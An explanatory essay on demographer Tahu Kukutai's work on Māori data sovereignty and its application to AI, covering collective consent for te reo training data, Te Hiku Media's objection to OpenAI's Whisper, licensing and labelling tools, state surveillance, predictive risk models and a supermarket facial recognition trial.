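# Tahu Kukutai on Māori data sovereignty, AI and algorithms

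## What is Māori data sovereignty, and why does Kukutai apply it to AI?

Tahu Kukutai is a demographer at the University of Waikato in New Zealand and a founding member of the country's Māori Data Sovereignty Network. Māori data sovereignty is the claim that Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, hold inherent, collective rights over the collection, ownership and use of Māori data. Māori data covers digital or digitisable information about, from or connected to Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. Examples include a census return, a recording of an elder speaking te reo Māori (the Māori language) and a photograph of a face. Kukutai's position on artificial intelligence follows largely from this broad definition. If Māori have authority over how others use and reuse their data, that authority also applies when AI systems use it.

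### From demography to data sovereignty

Kukutai came to Māori data sovereignty through demography. The *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai* (2025), a statement to the Waitangi Tribunal, lists a master's degree in demography from Waikato, a doctorate in sociology from Stanford and 25 years of population research, much of it on iwi (tribes), census methods and the ways governments classify ethnicity. Kukutai treats census-taking as political. Kukutai reports that in the census round of 2005 to 2014, only 45 per cent of census-taking countries with Indigenous peoples identified them in the census.

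In 2016 Kukutai and John Taylor edited *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Toward an Agenda*. In *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, West (2025) dates the field's formal beginning to that volume but traces its roots to older work on research ethics, intellectual property and tribal self-government. In *Maramara me te Iwi Taketake*, Cleave (2021) describes its main aim as a shift from data that serve government requirements to data that support Indigenous peoples' own development plans.

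The network, Te Mana Raraunga, grew out of a workshop in Australia in July 2015 and held its first meeting that October, according to Te Mana Raraunga's *Māori Data Sovereignty Network*. Kukutai is also a founding member of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which launched in 2019 and links similar networks in several countries. Since December 2023 she has written for the "Expert Voices" column in the journal *Science* about Indigenous data sovereignty, community projects in New Zealand, the census and, with a co-author, genomic data from plants and animals.

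### Why Kukutai calls Māori data a taonga

In the 2025 brief, Kukutai states without qualification that Māori data is a taonga, a treasure that can be tangible or intangible. *Māori Data Sovereignty and Privacy* (Kukutai, Cassim and colleagues, 2023) gives the fuller reasoning, starting with Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown that New Zealanders treat as the country's founding document. Article 2 guarantees iwi and hapū (sub-tribes) their authority over all their taonga. Whether something is a taonga matters because it indicates how strong the Māori interest in it is, and so how much "active protection" the Crown (the New Zealand state) owes it.

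To extend the argument from physical treasures to information, Kukutai and colleagues rely on the Waitangi Tribunal, the standing body that inquires into alleged Crown breaches of Te Tiriti. In 1999 the Tribunal described the promotion of te reo Māori as a taonga and recommended equal protection for the radio spectrum as a means of promoting the language. In 2011 it extended the idea to "taonga works" such as carvings and chants, each with guardians whose duty comes through whakapapa (genealogy and the relations it records). In a 2021 report on a trans-Pacific trade agreement, the Tribunal found that the Māori knowledge system is itself a taonga, that the governance of the digital domain could affect the system's integrity, and that the Crown has a heightened duty of protection in such a fast-changing field.

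The Tribunal did not call all data taonga, and it left open which kinds would qualify by themselves. Kukutai and colleagues acknowledge this, and infer from the rulings only that some data may need particular protection because of their sensitivity, their value or the setting in which someone uses them. They base the wider claim that Māori data are taonga on tikanga, the customary values and protocols that govern right conduct. In tikanga, everything has mauri, a life force, and the mauri of data and of the people connected to it depend on each other. They conclude that privacy law should recognise Māori data as taonga.

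So the general claim relies more on tikanga than on the Tribunal. The Tribunal's reports alone fairly easily support protecting language recordings and genealogies, but less easily support protecting tax records. Others in the movement make the claim more conditionally. In *Māori Data Sovereignty*, Hudson (2018) quotes Will Edwards of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which represents tribal interests in data, as calling all data "potential taonga", depending on its usefulness to the collective.

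Under Te Tiriti, the 1840 treaty, the Crown has a duty of protection. Kukutai and colleagues read it as including a responsibility to influence the conditions under which private companies, including technology firms, collect, store and share Māori data. In the 2025 brief, Kukutai accuses the Crown of negligence over data about Māori women. She wants it to fund and facilitate Māori authority over the data rather than collect more.

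### Sovereignty, governance and the principles

Data sovereignty usually refers to which country's laws apply to a server. In *Indigenous data sovereignty*, the first of the *Science* columns, Kukutai (2023) calls this too narrow because it assumes that power rightfully belongs to the nation state.

In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Indigenous Data Governance*, a paper for a United Nations expert seminar, Kukutai (2024) distinguishes Indigenous data sovereignty from data governance, which official documents often treat as the same thing. Only Indigenous peoples can realise Indigenous data sovereignty, but any holder of the data, including a ministry, a university or a company, can adopt data governance, the rules and decision-making that give effect to Indigenous peoples' rights over data. A ministry therefore cannot claim to exercise Māori data sovereignty by writing a policy, though it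 can run its databases under rules that make Māori the decision-makers about access and use. Māori can still share data with the Crown and non-Māori organisations, provided that Māori decide what to share, with whom and on what terms. The Māori Data Governance Model of 2023, which Kukutai co-authored, gives public agencies instructions for governing data this way.

Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) set out six values on which such rules should rest:

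- Rangatiratanga (authority): Māori have an inherent right to control Māori data from creation to reuse, and holders should store the data in New Zealand whenever possible.
- Whakapapa (relationships): all data have a genealogy, so the accompanying records should show where they came from and why someone collected them.
- Whanaungatanga (obligations): data holders answer to the people from whom the data derive, and must balance individual rights with those of the group.
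- Kotahitanga (collective benefit): data systems should benefit Māori individually and together, which requires a trained Māori workforce.
- Manaakitanga (reciprocity): data use should uphold Māori dignity and rest on free, prior and informed consent.
- Kaitiakitanga (guardianship): tikanga should guide the use of Māori data, and Māori decide which data are open and which restricted.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance has a shorter, international set of principles known as CARE. Collective benefit means that data systems should benefit Indigenous peoples, and Authority to control means that those peoples govern the data. Responsibility means that data users must show how their work supports Indigenous self-determination, and Ethics means that Indigenous rights and wellbeing come first at every stage. CARE is a response to the open data movement, which promotes free sharing of datasets.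 In *Indigenous data sovereignty*, Rainie, Kukutai and colleagues describe open data as a "site of tension" because it can serve Indigenous peoples' development but can also continue older patterns of taking from them. UNESCO has since affirmed the CARE principles in its recommendation on open science.

### Why protecting individuals is not enough

New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 protects information about "an identifiable individual". Most of that protection ends once a data holder removes everything that could identify a particular person. Kukutai and colleagues object that modern analysis often doesn't require identifying anyone. A firm or agency links datasets, finds a pattern that some of the people in them share, and treats everyone who fits the pattern accordingly. This only requires classifying people, which is easier than identifying them. The people grouped together may never learn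 that the group exists, and a decision based on the pattern can also affect people the system has not yet observed.

Data can also harm a group without sophisticated software. If an open dataset shows that one community has a very high rate of some illness, the finding can affect every member even though it names nobody. Removing names also gives less protection to people in small populations. Kukutai and colleagues cite a dataset from Queensland, Australia, with individual records of people who sought treatment for alcohol and other drug problems. It has three categories of Indigenous status and one for everybody else, which leaves some Indigenous people grouped with very few others. Anyone who knows a little about such a person can find their record. With genetic data, one person's consent can expose their relatives. Police have identified serious criminals through DNA that relatives had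 uploaded voluntarily.

This is good evidence that individual privacy law misses some harms. But it applies to any group, including one created only by an algorithm, and many of the examples come from outside New Zealand. The conclusion that Māori should decide what happens to the data needs another premise. Kukutai and colleagues provide it by distinguishing group privacy, which adds up the members' privacy interests, from collective privacy, which belongs to a people with a right to govern itself. That right comes from Te Tiriti and the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. A reader who accepts all the points about linkage and inference but doubts that self-determination extends to information could still prefer a stronger privacy regulator to Māori control.

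Te Mana Raraunga makes its strongest collective claim in a clause on balancing rights: "In some contexts, collective Māori rights will prevail over those of individuals." Kukutai repeats the clause in her 2023 column and gives genomic data, tribal data and traditional knowledge as examples of data with a clear collective dimension.

The obvious objection is that collective control can override individual autonomy. Most privacy law rests on the view that privacy protects a person's control over their own life, including over who learns what about them. A Māori woman who wants to give her genome to a medical study, or to keep her health records from a tribal organisation, could find that a collective has decided otherwise. It is also unclear who speaks for the collective. Kukutai's own brief records her descent from four tribal groups, and the six principles do not settle which of them would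 decide about data concerning her.

The conflict has already reached court. In 2021 the Whānau Ora Commissioning Agency (legally Te Pou Matakana) asked the Ministry of Health for the contact details and vaccination status of individual Māori in the North Island, so that it could try to raise COVID-19 vaccination rates. At one point in the dispute, 58.1 per cent of Māori had received a second dose, compared with 80.4 per cent of the rest of the population. The Ministry refused twice, citing privacy. The High Court set aside both refusals, and the Ministry released the data on conditions that included deleting it later. Kukutai and colleagues welcome the ruling as a strong basis for Māori access to Crown-held data, but acknowledge that the balance between individual and collective rights remains largely unresolved. They insist that collective privacy does not cancel individual privacy, but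 leave open when a set of personal records becomes collective data and how anyone should seek consent for its use. The case also offers limited guidance for other situations, because overriding individual privacy is easiest to justify in an emergency with lives at stake.

### The 2018 census

The 2018 census missed about a third of Māori and Pacific peoples. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, added the missing people using other government records, including prison records. Its first choice for additional data was the 2013 census, so someone who returned no form in 2018 could appear in the results with a five-year-old answer. StatsChat (2025) notes that 15 per cent of the "yes" values in the variable on Māori descent for electoral purposes came from 2013 answers.

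Kukutai sat on the external panel that reviewed the quality of the 2018 data. She wrote about the case with Donna Cormack and Chris Cormack in The Spinoff's *Whose data is it anyway?* (2020). They accept that the repair was lawful. The law makes census participation compulsory, and Stats NZ had de-identified the linked data. They ask whether the practice was ethical, whose ethics should count and who gets to decide. They write that a Māori data sovereignty approach would have put the affected groups at the centre of the decision.

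They do not point to anyone the repair harmed, and Kukutai's other work suggests a case in its favour. Gaps in official data leave Māori less visible to the people who allocate resources, which is the main complaint in the 2025 brief. Census figures also help determine the number of Māori electorates, as the political scientist Lara Greaves points out in Science Media Centre's *Nationwide census scrapped*. The objection is therefore to how Stats NZ made the decision, and it would stand even if Māori would have agreed to the repair had anyone asked them.

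The argument has more force now that an emergency measure is becoming the normal method. In June 2025 the government announced that administrative records and smaller surveys would replace the census from 2030. In *Scrapping the national census raises data sovereignty and surveillance fears for Māori*, Greaves, Tarapa-Dewes and colleagues (2025) call the move "not necessarily bad in principle", given proper resources and respect for Te Tiriti. Kukutai opposes it. She told the Science Media Centre that Stats NZ claims a "social licence" to reuse personal information without informed consent, although only about a quarter of people in research it had commissioned knew the organisation well. In the brief, Kukutai adds that collective consent is almost impossible to uphold when every contact with an agency generates more data.

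### When AI enters Kukutai's writing

Training an algorithm on existing records raises the same problem as the census repair, because people gave information for one purpose and someone else used it for another. Kukutai has written briefly about AI, mostly treating it as a further use of data.

In one sentence of *Reflections on Indigenous sovereignty*, from July 2019, Kukutai (2019) lists AI among the technologies that could greatly improve human health and wellbeing, but observes that the benefits are far from equally shared. In the co-authored privacy paper of March 2023, Kukutai and colleagues derive two rights for Māori from tapu, the set of restrictions around what is sacred. These are the right to know whether their data help to develop or train algorithms, and the right to opt out. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Data Sovereignty* records that at a parliamentary forum later that year,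 Kukutai spoke on data governance and James Maclaurin of the University of Otago spoke on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In the *Science* column of December 2023, Kukutai extends informed consent to later uses "by humans and machines", and mentions that Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, objected to OpenAI's use of Māori language data.

Kukutai's most direct statement on AI is in the United Nations paper of December 2024, which includes the use of data by "deductive and generative Artificial Intelligence systems" within data governance. None of the other texts in this chronology names generative AI, and this paper mentions it only in that phrase, without separately discussing chatbots or image generators. In the Tribunal brief a year later, Kukutai says that Māori should have the right to interrogate and influence algorithms, but this is only part of one item in a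 list of eight.

That December 2025 brief appears to be Kukutai's latest statement on the subject, but others in the movement have issued warnings in 2026. In June, Waatea News' *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (2026) reported concerns that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protection for Māori data, images, language and creative works. It featured Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in Māori data sovereignty and cyber ethics.

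## Why does Kukutai say AI developers need Māori consent for language and other training data?

Kukutai's case for consent over language data is spread across two *Science* columns. The December 2023 column sets the standard for consent. In the second, Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, applies the idea of collective rights to te reo Māori. She does not set out a formal argument, but together the columns support this one:

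1. New Zealand law recognises te reo Māori as a taonga that belongs to the Māori people.
2. The government suppressed the language for many decades, and Māori organisations have worked to revive it since the 1970s.
3. A people holds rights over its taonga collectively, so anyone who wants to use data derived from the language needs that people's informed consent.
4. Developers who gather recordings and text from the web do not ask for it.
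5. They should therefore obtain Māori consent before they train AI systems on such material.

The third step is the most open to dispute. Legal recognition of te reo as a taonga creates duties for the Crown, not for foreign AI companies. It also covers the language, while a training set consists of particular recordings and texts. To extend the argument to those recordings and texts, Kukutai needs the wider claim that Māori data are taonga too.

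### What collective consent involves

Collective consent is permission that a community gives for the use of its data. It follows the Indigenous rights standard of free, prior and informed consent, under which a community decides without pressure, in advance and knowing what it is agreeing to. Kukutai writes that the community should know why someone is collecting the data and how they will disclose and use it. The rule also covers later uses by machines. If an elder records a story for a tribal radio archive, a developer needs permission to train a speech model on the recording, even if the station has put it online.

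A recent study shows how this can work on a small scale. In *If It Don't Talk, It's Not Whakapapa Data*, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai (2026) worked with Ngāti Tiipa, a hapū (sub-tribe) near the mouth of the Waikato River, to find out what its members regard as genealogical data. The researchers first obtained the community's consent at a committee meeting of its main marae (communal meeting place), then asked 23 members individually. Members could decline because their individual consent was also required. The arrangement gives less choice to a member who wants to take part after the committee has refused.

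### Whisper and the charge of misappropriation

The main case is Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that they trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet. Te reo Māori accounted for 1,381 of those hours, or about 0.2 per cent. The paper's chart of training hours does not include Māori among the languages with same-language transcripts, so these hours were probably Māori speech paired with English text, which taught the model to translate. An automated detector assigned the language labels, so the Māori total is an estimate.

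Radford and colleagues describe several filters that removed machine-written transcripts, duplicates and most recordings whose language did not match the text. None of the filters checked whether anyone had given permission.

The charge of misappropriation comes from staff at the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, who published it on the blog of their Papa Reo language technology project. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) call Whisper's ability to transcribe many languages ground-breaking. According to extracts in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, they were at first excited about adapting Whisper into a bilingual Māori and English model, but then asked where its training data had come from. They inferred that OpenAI had scraped it from the web, and objected that developers often have no right to use such material or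 build derived works from it. They also warned that authoritarian governments could adapt open models like Whisper to monitor Indigenous groups.

In the 2023 column, Kukutai reports that Te Hiku has accused OpenAI and Lionbridge, a translation company, of digitally misappropriating Māori language data, though she does not make the accusation herself. She also cites Te Hiku's description of data as the last frontier of colonisation. This is data colonialism, the idea that taking a people's data for others' benefit continues the colonial taking of land and resources.

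OpenAI's paper confirms that the audio came from the internet, but it does not identify the websites or their terms of use. Some of the recordings may have carried open licences. OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment in 2023 for *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI trained on te reo without a process for seeking Māori consent, but weaker evidence that it broke any particular owner's terms.

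Te Hiku's staff also go further than Kukutai does in these columns, arguing that only Māori should sell Māori language services because non-Māori once tried to make the language extinct. That history is a reason for Māori to share in any profits from the language, and perhaps to have first claim to them, but it doesn't by itself show that nobody else may profit.

### Te Hiku's tools and licences

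Te Hiku accepts the technology but objects to losing control of it. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* recounts that by 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but that transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. With a local data company, it built Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool. It also has a pronunciation app, Rongo, which gives learners feedback on individual letters after they read a sentence aloud. Both rely on the Papa Reo API, which lets other software use Te Hiku's speech models.

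Anyone who wants to use the interface has to accept a Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) Licence. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* and Kukutai's 2024 summary of it give these main terms:

- Te Hiku may grant access to people whose intentions fit tikanga and Māori values. They must sign a legally binding agreement. The terms contain no test of ancestry.
- Te Hiku remains the guardian of the interface.
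- Users may not employ it for surveillance or tracking, to build Māori corpora (collections of text or speech), to mine Māori data, or for anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles.
- Whoever submits data remains its guardian, and decides in line with the relevant tikanga whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

The ban on building corpora protects training data, the scarcest resource in speech technology. Without it, a company could run years of Māori broadcasts through the interface and train a competing model on the transcripts. Te Hiku Media applies the same rule to Kaituhi, where organisations keep guardianship of what they upload. Under Rongo's licence, by contrast, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings that learners share. It may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research, but only in ways that fit its values and help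 to revive, preserve or promote te reo.

Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, says the licence aims to build Māori capability, maintain sovereignty and return benefits to the community the data came from. In practice, these benefits are mostly better language tools and skilled jobs rather than royalties. Te Hiku chose not to release its tools openly because, it argues, most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from such public goods, so open release would mainly help others.

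These terms bind only the people who agree to them, though. OpenAI found its audio on the web and did not need Te Hiku's interface, so the terms could not have prevented Whisper. They do let Te Hiku offer a useful service without giving others the means to replace it.

### Labels and benefit-sharing

Kukutai describes a gentler tool, Traditional Knowledge labels, for material that others already hold. These digital tags originated in the United States. Communities attach them to their cultural material in public collections to record where it came from and how they expect others to treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in northeastern North America, have applied them to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress.

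Māori and American researchers designed a related set of ten Biocultural labels for research data, including genetic sequences. One label shows that a community has set consent conditions, and others show that it is open to collaboration or commercial use. Three iwi have applied such labels to a national biodiversity database of plants, fungi and microbes. A commercial laboratory collected samples of environmental DNA, the traces that organisms leave behind, and another iwi has labelled them.

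Kukutai presents the labels as a possible tool for fairer benefit-sharing, especially when someone commercialises the data. They can help by showing a company which community to approach. But Kukutai acknowledges that Traditional Knowledge labels have no legal force, and describes them as a resource for institutions that already want to do the right thing. Her examples come from archives and biology. A label could guide an AI developer only if it stayed attached to the copied file and the developer looked for it.

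### Why whakapapa data are more sensitive

Whakapapa data include family trees, DNA and knowledge connecting people to ancestral mountains, rivers, plants and animals. Many Māori consider them tapu, or sacred, and Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai place them in the most sensitive category. They are also collective, because one person's disclosure reveals information about their relatives. People looking for their ancestry used to visit a guardian who kept the family's genealogical book, but now they can upload their DNA to a commercial website. In 2023 New Zealand police began a trial that used relatives' DNA to trace suspects in unsolved cases.

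Some records, such as birth certificates, are plainly whakapapa data, while others become so only when someone with the right knowledge reads them. At one of the Ngāti Tiipa gatherings, participants looked at an old coroner's inquiry from the national archives. One participant worked out from the surnames and ages that several people in it were siblings. A younger relative then realised that they were the brothers and sisters of a woman in the room.

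This finding makes consent harder for AI developers to manage. A company could promise to leave family trees out of its training data, but only the family could recognise the coroner's inquiry as genealogy. Any workable protection would therefore have to involve the families before the data leave the archive.

Kukutai's example of a safer design is an app from Āhau, a Māori technology company, that lets families record their ancestry and share it within their kinship group. The app encrypts the information and stores it on users' devices or on a computer that belongs to the group. Āhau keeps no copy, so it cannot sell the information or train AI on it. According to the study, though, the commercial sites can help people who lost contact with their families through adoption find them again.

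### Who can consent for te reo Māori?

The Ngāti Tiipa study had an identifiable community, a committee that could speak for it and a narrow purpose. Te reo Māori, by contrast, belongs to many iwi with different dialects, and Ngāti Tiipa is one of 33 hapū and iwi in the Waikato-Tainui confederation. No general model of te reo would have valid consent if every such group could veto the use of the language, but letting any one group approve it for everybody would make the consent of the others mean little.

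In her columns, Kukutai does not name a body that could give consent for the language as a whole. The Biocultural label "Multiple communities" marks data in which several groups have rights, but it does not specify what happens when they disagree. Kukutai is clearer about whakapapa data, for which the 2026 study concludes that families and hapū are the best guardians.

Others in the movement also favour working at the level of the iwi or marae. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, told RNZ's *How will ChatGPT impact te reo Māori?* (2023) that Māori could keep sovereignty over an AI system if they trained it themselves, controlled it at iwi level and kept it isolated from the large companies. In September 2025, Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o Te Reo Māori* described a conversational tutor that Lee Palamo is developing with relatives in Ngāti Awa, their own iwi, before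 adapting it to other dialects. The technologist Amber Craig told Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, that people at Papawai Marae are working out how to bring data about their land and water back to the marae and host it there.

Smaller units make consent easier to obtain, but they leave each model with less data. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, an undated University of Waikato paper that tested models released up to mid-2024, estimates that good transcription takes thousands of hours of recordings in a given language. Few iwi could supply that much alone. An iwi could instead adapt a large model already trained on some te reo, as Te Hiku's staff first hoped to do with Whisper, but its model would then be built on data whose collection the iwi objects to.

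Karaitiana Taiuru, the Māori data specialist, raises a more basic doubt, telling Te Ao Māori News that companies already have the language, that a language is "not a property right" and that no one person can own it. In an earlier blog post, Taiuru called Māori perhaps the biggest culprits in commercialising te reo, pointing to an online dictionary that charges its users, and complained that nobody objects until a Māori business is under threat. Taiuru still wants limits, particularly on whakapapa and oral traditions. Māori can still demand consent, since a people may treat its own members differently from outsiders, but the criticism undermines the idea that Māori agree on what they would be consenting to.

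### Public text and trained models

Publishing something does not mean agreeing to every later use of it. A broadcaster that puts an interview online for listeners has not obviously agreed to its use in a commercial model. This principle is harder to apply to te reo text on the web, much of which comes from official bodies or volunteers. The Waikato researchers used Wikipedia articles, parliamentary debates, theses from open university repositories and government documents that they had gathered with a web crawl. They support Māori data sovereignty and kept the data on university machines in Hamilton, but Kukutai's rule on secondary uses, read strictly, would still cover their crawl. A rule that treated their crawl differently from OpenAI's would have to depend on who controls the resulting model and who benefits from it, as well as how the developer obtained the text.

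Refusing consent has limited effect once a company has trained a model. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the AI model-hosting website Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that Whisper's developers consult Māori and retrain the model without te reo. Another user replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because no one else had the training data, and suggested a workaround. Whisper predicts the language of the audio before transcribing it, and a programmer can set the probability of Māori to zero. This stops the model from producing Māori transcripts but doesn't remove what it learned from its training recordings, and anyone running their own copy can skip the step.

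A user posting as "mahelona" then explained that the objectors wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, but did not want access to it. A company can disclose this information after training, and unless it does, communities cannot tell whether their recordings were used. Disclosure also lets communities negotiate over future models, even if nobody can withdraw a model that has already been released.

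### Would withholding data weaken the language?

According to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, everyday services that work only in major languages push speakers of smaller ones to switch. Taiuru also said in 2025 that young people barely used te reo on social media until the platforms supported it. If Māori withheld their data and models became worse at te reo as a result, the young people its revival depends on could use the language less.

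So far, the lack of consent has not kept te reo out of AI systems. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, an improved version of Whisper made 38.5 errors for every 100 words of te reo, compared with 3 for Spanish. The Waikato researchers got very good results from a later version, but tried it on only a few recordings. The small text models they could run on their own machines were poor. One, answering in te reo, described Te Tiriti as a covenant between the governments of India and Asia. *LIBRA* (2025), which measures bias in language models using New Zealand news, reports that the Māori words common in New Zealand English are scarce in training data and often cause difficulty. None of this covers the models of late 2026.

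Large commercial models were already much better in 2023. That June, Keegan found ChatGPT's te reo worryingly good, suspected that OpenAI had taken the data from social media, and feared that the language might drift towards the chatbot's version of it. Ngahiwi Apanui, who heads the Māori Language Commission, was more relaxed in 2025. Speaking in te reo, Apanui told people who fear the technology that the horse had already bolted.

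Two Māori contributors to the RNZ report took more open positions. Ngapera Riley, who runs Figure.NZ, which makes New Zealand data available to the public, shares the worry about misuse but has decided it is better to let people use information than to hide it. Riley hopes tools like ChatGPT can help preserve te reo if Māori are actively involved and people check the output. Sonny Ngatai, who promotes the language, wants to see it everywhere, from chocolate wrappers to ChatGPT, but would not extend this to stories, narratives and tikanga, where Ngatai thinks Māori intellectual property needs protection.

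Ngatai's distinction is close to Kukutai's own view that some data need more protection than others. It suggests a possible compromise in which everyday language would be fairly open and groups would control their own whakapapa and traditional knowledge. Kukutai has not proposed this for AI training, and her rule on consent has no exception for ordinary speech. Her work comes closest to a reply in its emphasis on Māori-built tools, which would bring the language into AI without handing it to outside companies. Kirikowhai Mikaere, who co-wrote the Māori Data Governance Model with her, makes a similar point in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, calling for AI systems that "uplift our people". Such tools would answer the worry about a weakened language if they reached most speakers, but many learners will meet te reo in whichever chatbot they already use.

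## What does Kukutai object to in facial recognition and automated decisions about Māori?

It is much harder to avoid a supermarket camera or a risk score in a government file than to stop using a chatbot. Kukutai's objections to such systems start with the New Zealand state's history of surveilling Māori. In *Indigenous Peoples, Data, and the Coloniality of Surveillance*, Cormack and Kukutai (2022) argue that this surveillance is as old as colonisation, that it has put more Māori into official datasets, and that systems built on those datasets repeat the pattern.

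### From colonial records to risk scores

Plenty of evidence supports the historical part of the argument. Until the 1950s, census reports discussed the supposed Aryan and Asiatic origins of Māori, and officials tracked the number of "half-castes" as a measure of assimilation. When the state declared a Māori landowner to be European, the land lost the safeguards that applied to Māori land. Many tribes distrusted the census because they associated it with taxation, conscription and the loss of land. More recently, police used counter-terrorism law to carry out covert surveillance before raids in October 2007. Twelve of the 17 people they arrested were Māori, and no charges under that law followed.

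Cormack and Kukutai argue that past over-surveillance, especially by police and prisons, makes Māori more likely to appear in government datasets. Māori are about a sixth of the population, but they made up 52 per cent of prisoners in 2020 and more than 60 per cent of children in foster care in 2017. These figures show that Māori feature heavily in the records of such agencies, but not how much of this comes from closer watching rather than from poverty or differences in offending. The evidence is more direct in child protection, where the researcher Emily Keddell describes a "visibility bias" in which reports to the authorities over-identify poor families, and therefore Māori. The 2018 census, by contrast, missed many Māori.

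Predictive models learn from these records. New Zealand agencies have used predictive tools for youth unemployment, family violence, and reconviction and reimprisonment. In 2016 the Department of Corrections said it intended to build risk models for the entire population from the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a government database that links de-identified census, tax, health, education, welfare and police records. Child protection models are trained to predict "substantiation", an official finding that abuse or neglect occurred. Such a model learns which families the agency investigated and found against, but its training data leave out harm that nobody reported. It could therefore look accurate when tested against the agency's files while repeating the bias in them.

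In the last step, the scores direct officials' attention back to the same people, which produces more records. Kukutai and Maggie Walter argue that an algorithm targeting problems in which Indigenous people are over-represented ends up targeting Indigenous people. This can happen without any error. The Young Parent Payment, a benefit for parents aged 16 to 19, comes with data-sharing and monitoring that most other beneficiaries don't face, and Māori women account for more than half of teenage pregnancies. Cormack and Kukutai add that automation can hide the role of the officials who make the decisions.

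The evidence for this feedback loop is thinner than for the earlier steps. Cormack and Kukutai rely mainly on overseas research and do not measure the error rates of any New Zealand model for Māori and non-Māori. Agencies also have a reasonable motive for prediction, which is to help people before something goes wrong.

Cormack and Kukutai claim a collective right "to not be known by the state". Kukutai also complains that gaps in official data make Māori less visible. The two positions are consistent if the objection is to who decides when Māori are visible. Cormack and Kukutai also praise Māori health researchers who, for at least four decades, have used data about Māori to hold the state to account.

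### "Protecting pieces of us"

Kukutai wrote about biometric data in "Protecting pieces of us", her April 2025 column in *Science*. Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour used to identify or classify people. Facial recognition, for example, converts an image of a face into a digital map and compares it with those on a list.

The column argues for caution as these technologies spread. In the passage quoted in Scoop's *Māori Concerns About Misuse Of Facial Recognition Technology Highlighted In Science*, Kukutai writes that changing geopolitics has increased the risk from highly sensitive data falling into the wrong hands. She concludes that such data need more protection rather than less, and calls on regulators to protect them as strongly as possible. She lists four concerns that Māori have raised, and greater accuracy would help with some much more than others:

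- Misuse of biometric data, with the cultural harm it causes. Accuracy does not help here, because a correct face map is just as open to misuse. According to Biometric Update's *Maori expert criticizes New Zealand's biometric code*, the column cites a 2021 finding that police had unlawfully taken, stored and used people's biometric information, including that of young Māori.
- Racial bias and profiling. Accuracy helps in part. Better training data could reduce any gap in error rates between ethnic groups, but would not change whom staff choose to put on a watchlist.
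- Misidentification. This is the concern that accuracy answers most directly, although people who check the software's matches also make mistakes.
- Surveillance overreach. Greater accuracy could make this worse, since a system that rarely makes mistakes is a better tool for following people around.

Kukutai also makes a claim about worldview that would apply even if a system never made a mistake and its owner never misused the data. She writes that Māori see biometric information as inherently related to whakapapa, and so as having "a collective as well as a personal dimension", which Western privacy norms do not recognise. It follows that tikanga should govern how this information is protected.

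The four concerns, like the earlier examples of harm to groups, support stricter privacy law for everyone. Only the claim about whakapapa supports specifically Māori authority over face data. That claim is harder to establish for faces than for DNA because a face map reveals much less about a person's relatives. It therefore depends more on tikanga than on a measurable risk to those relatives.

### The Foodstuffs trial

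The largest local test of these concerns took place in 25 supermarkets, where the cooperative Foodstuffs North Island ran facial recognition from 8 February to 7 September 2024, comparing every shopper's face with a watchlist. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) counted 225,972,004 scans, including repeat scans of the same people. The system deleted 99.999 per cent of them within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, about three in ten of which did not lead to a confirmed match. The 1,208 confirmed matches amounted to one for roughly every 187,000 scans.

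The best-known mistake, which Kukutai cites in her column, involved Te Ani Solomon, a Māori mother in Rotorua. Conchie's *Supermarket facial recognition trial* (2024) reported that staff at a New World store mistook her for a thief the store had banned. Solomon said she felt "racially discriminated" against, while the store called the mistake "a genuine case of human error". According to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, staff turned her away even though she had shown identification. In RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024), Solomon said she would continue with a case at the Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming that the technology was discriminatory.

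Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster, who had recommended that Foodstuffs run a trial, found that it complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but judged that the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) lists the main safeguards. Stores could put only people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways on a watchlist, and could not include anyone under 18 or thought to be vulnerable. They could not share watchlists or use the images to train the software, and two trained staff had to check each alert. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the score needed for a match from 90 to 92.5 per cent. The finding covered only the trial, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition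 technology* says Foodstuffs would need to make further improvements before using the system permanently or in more stores.

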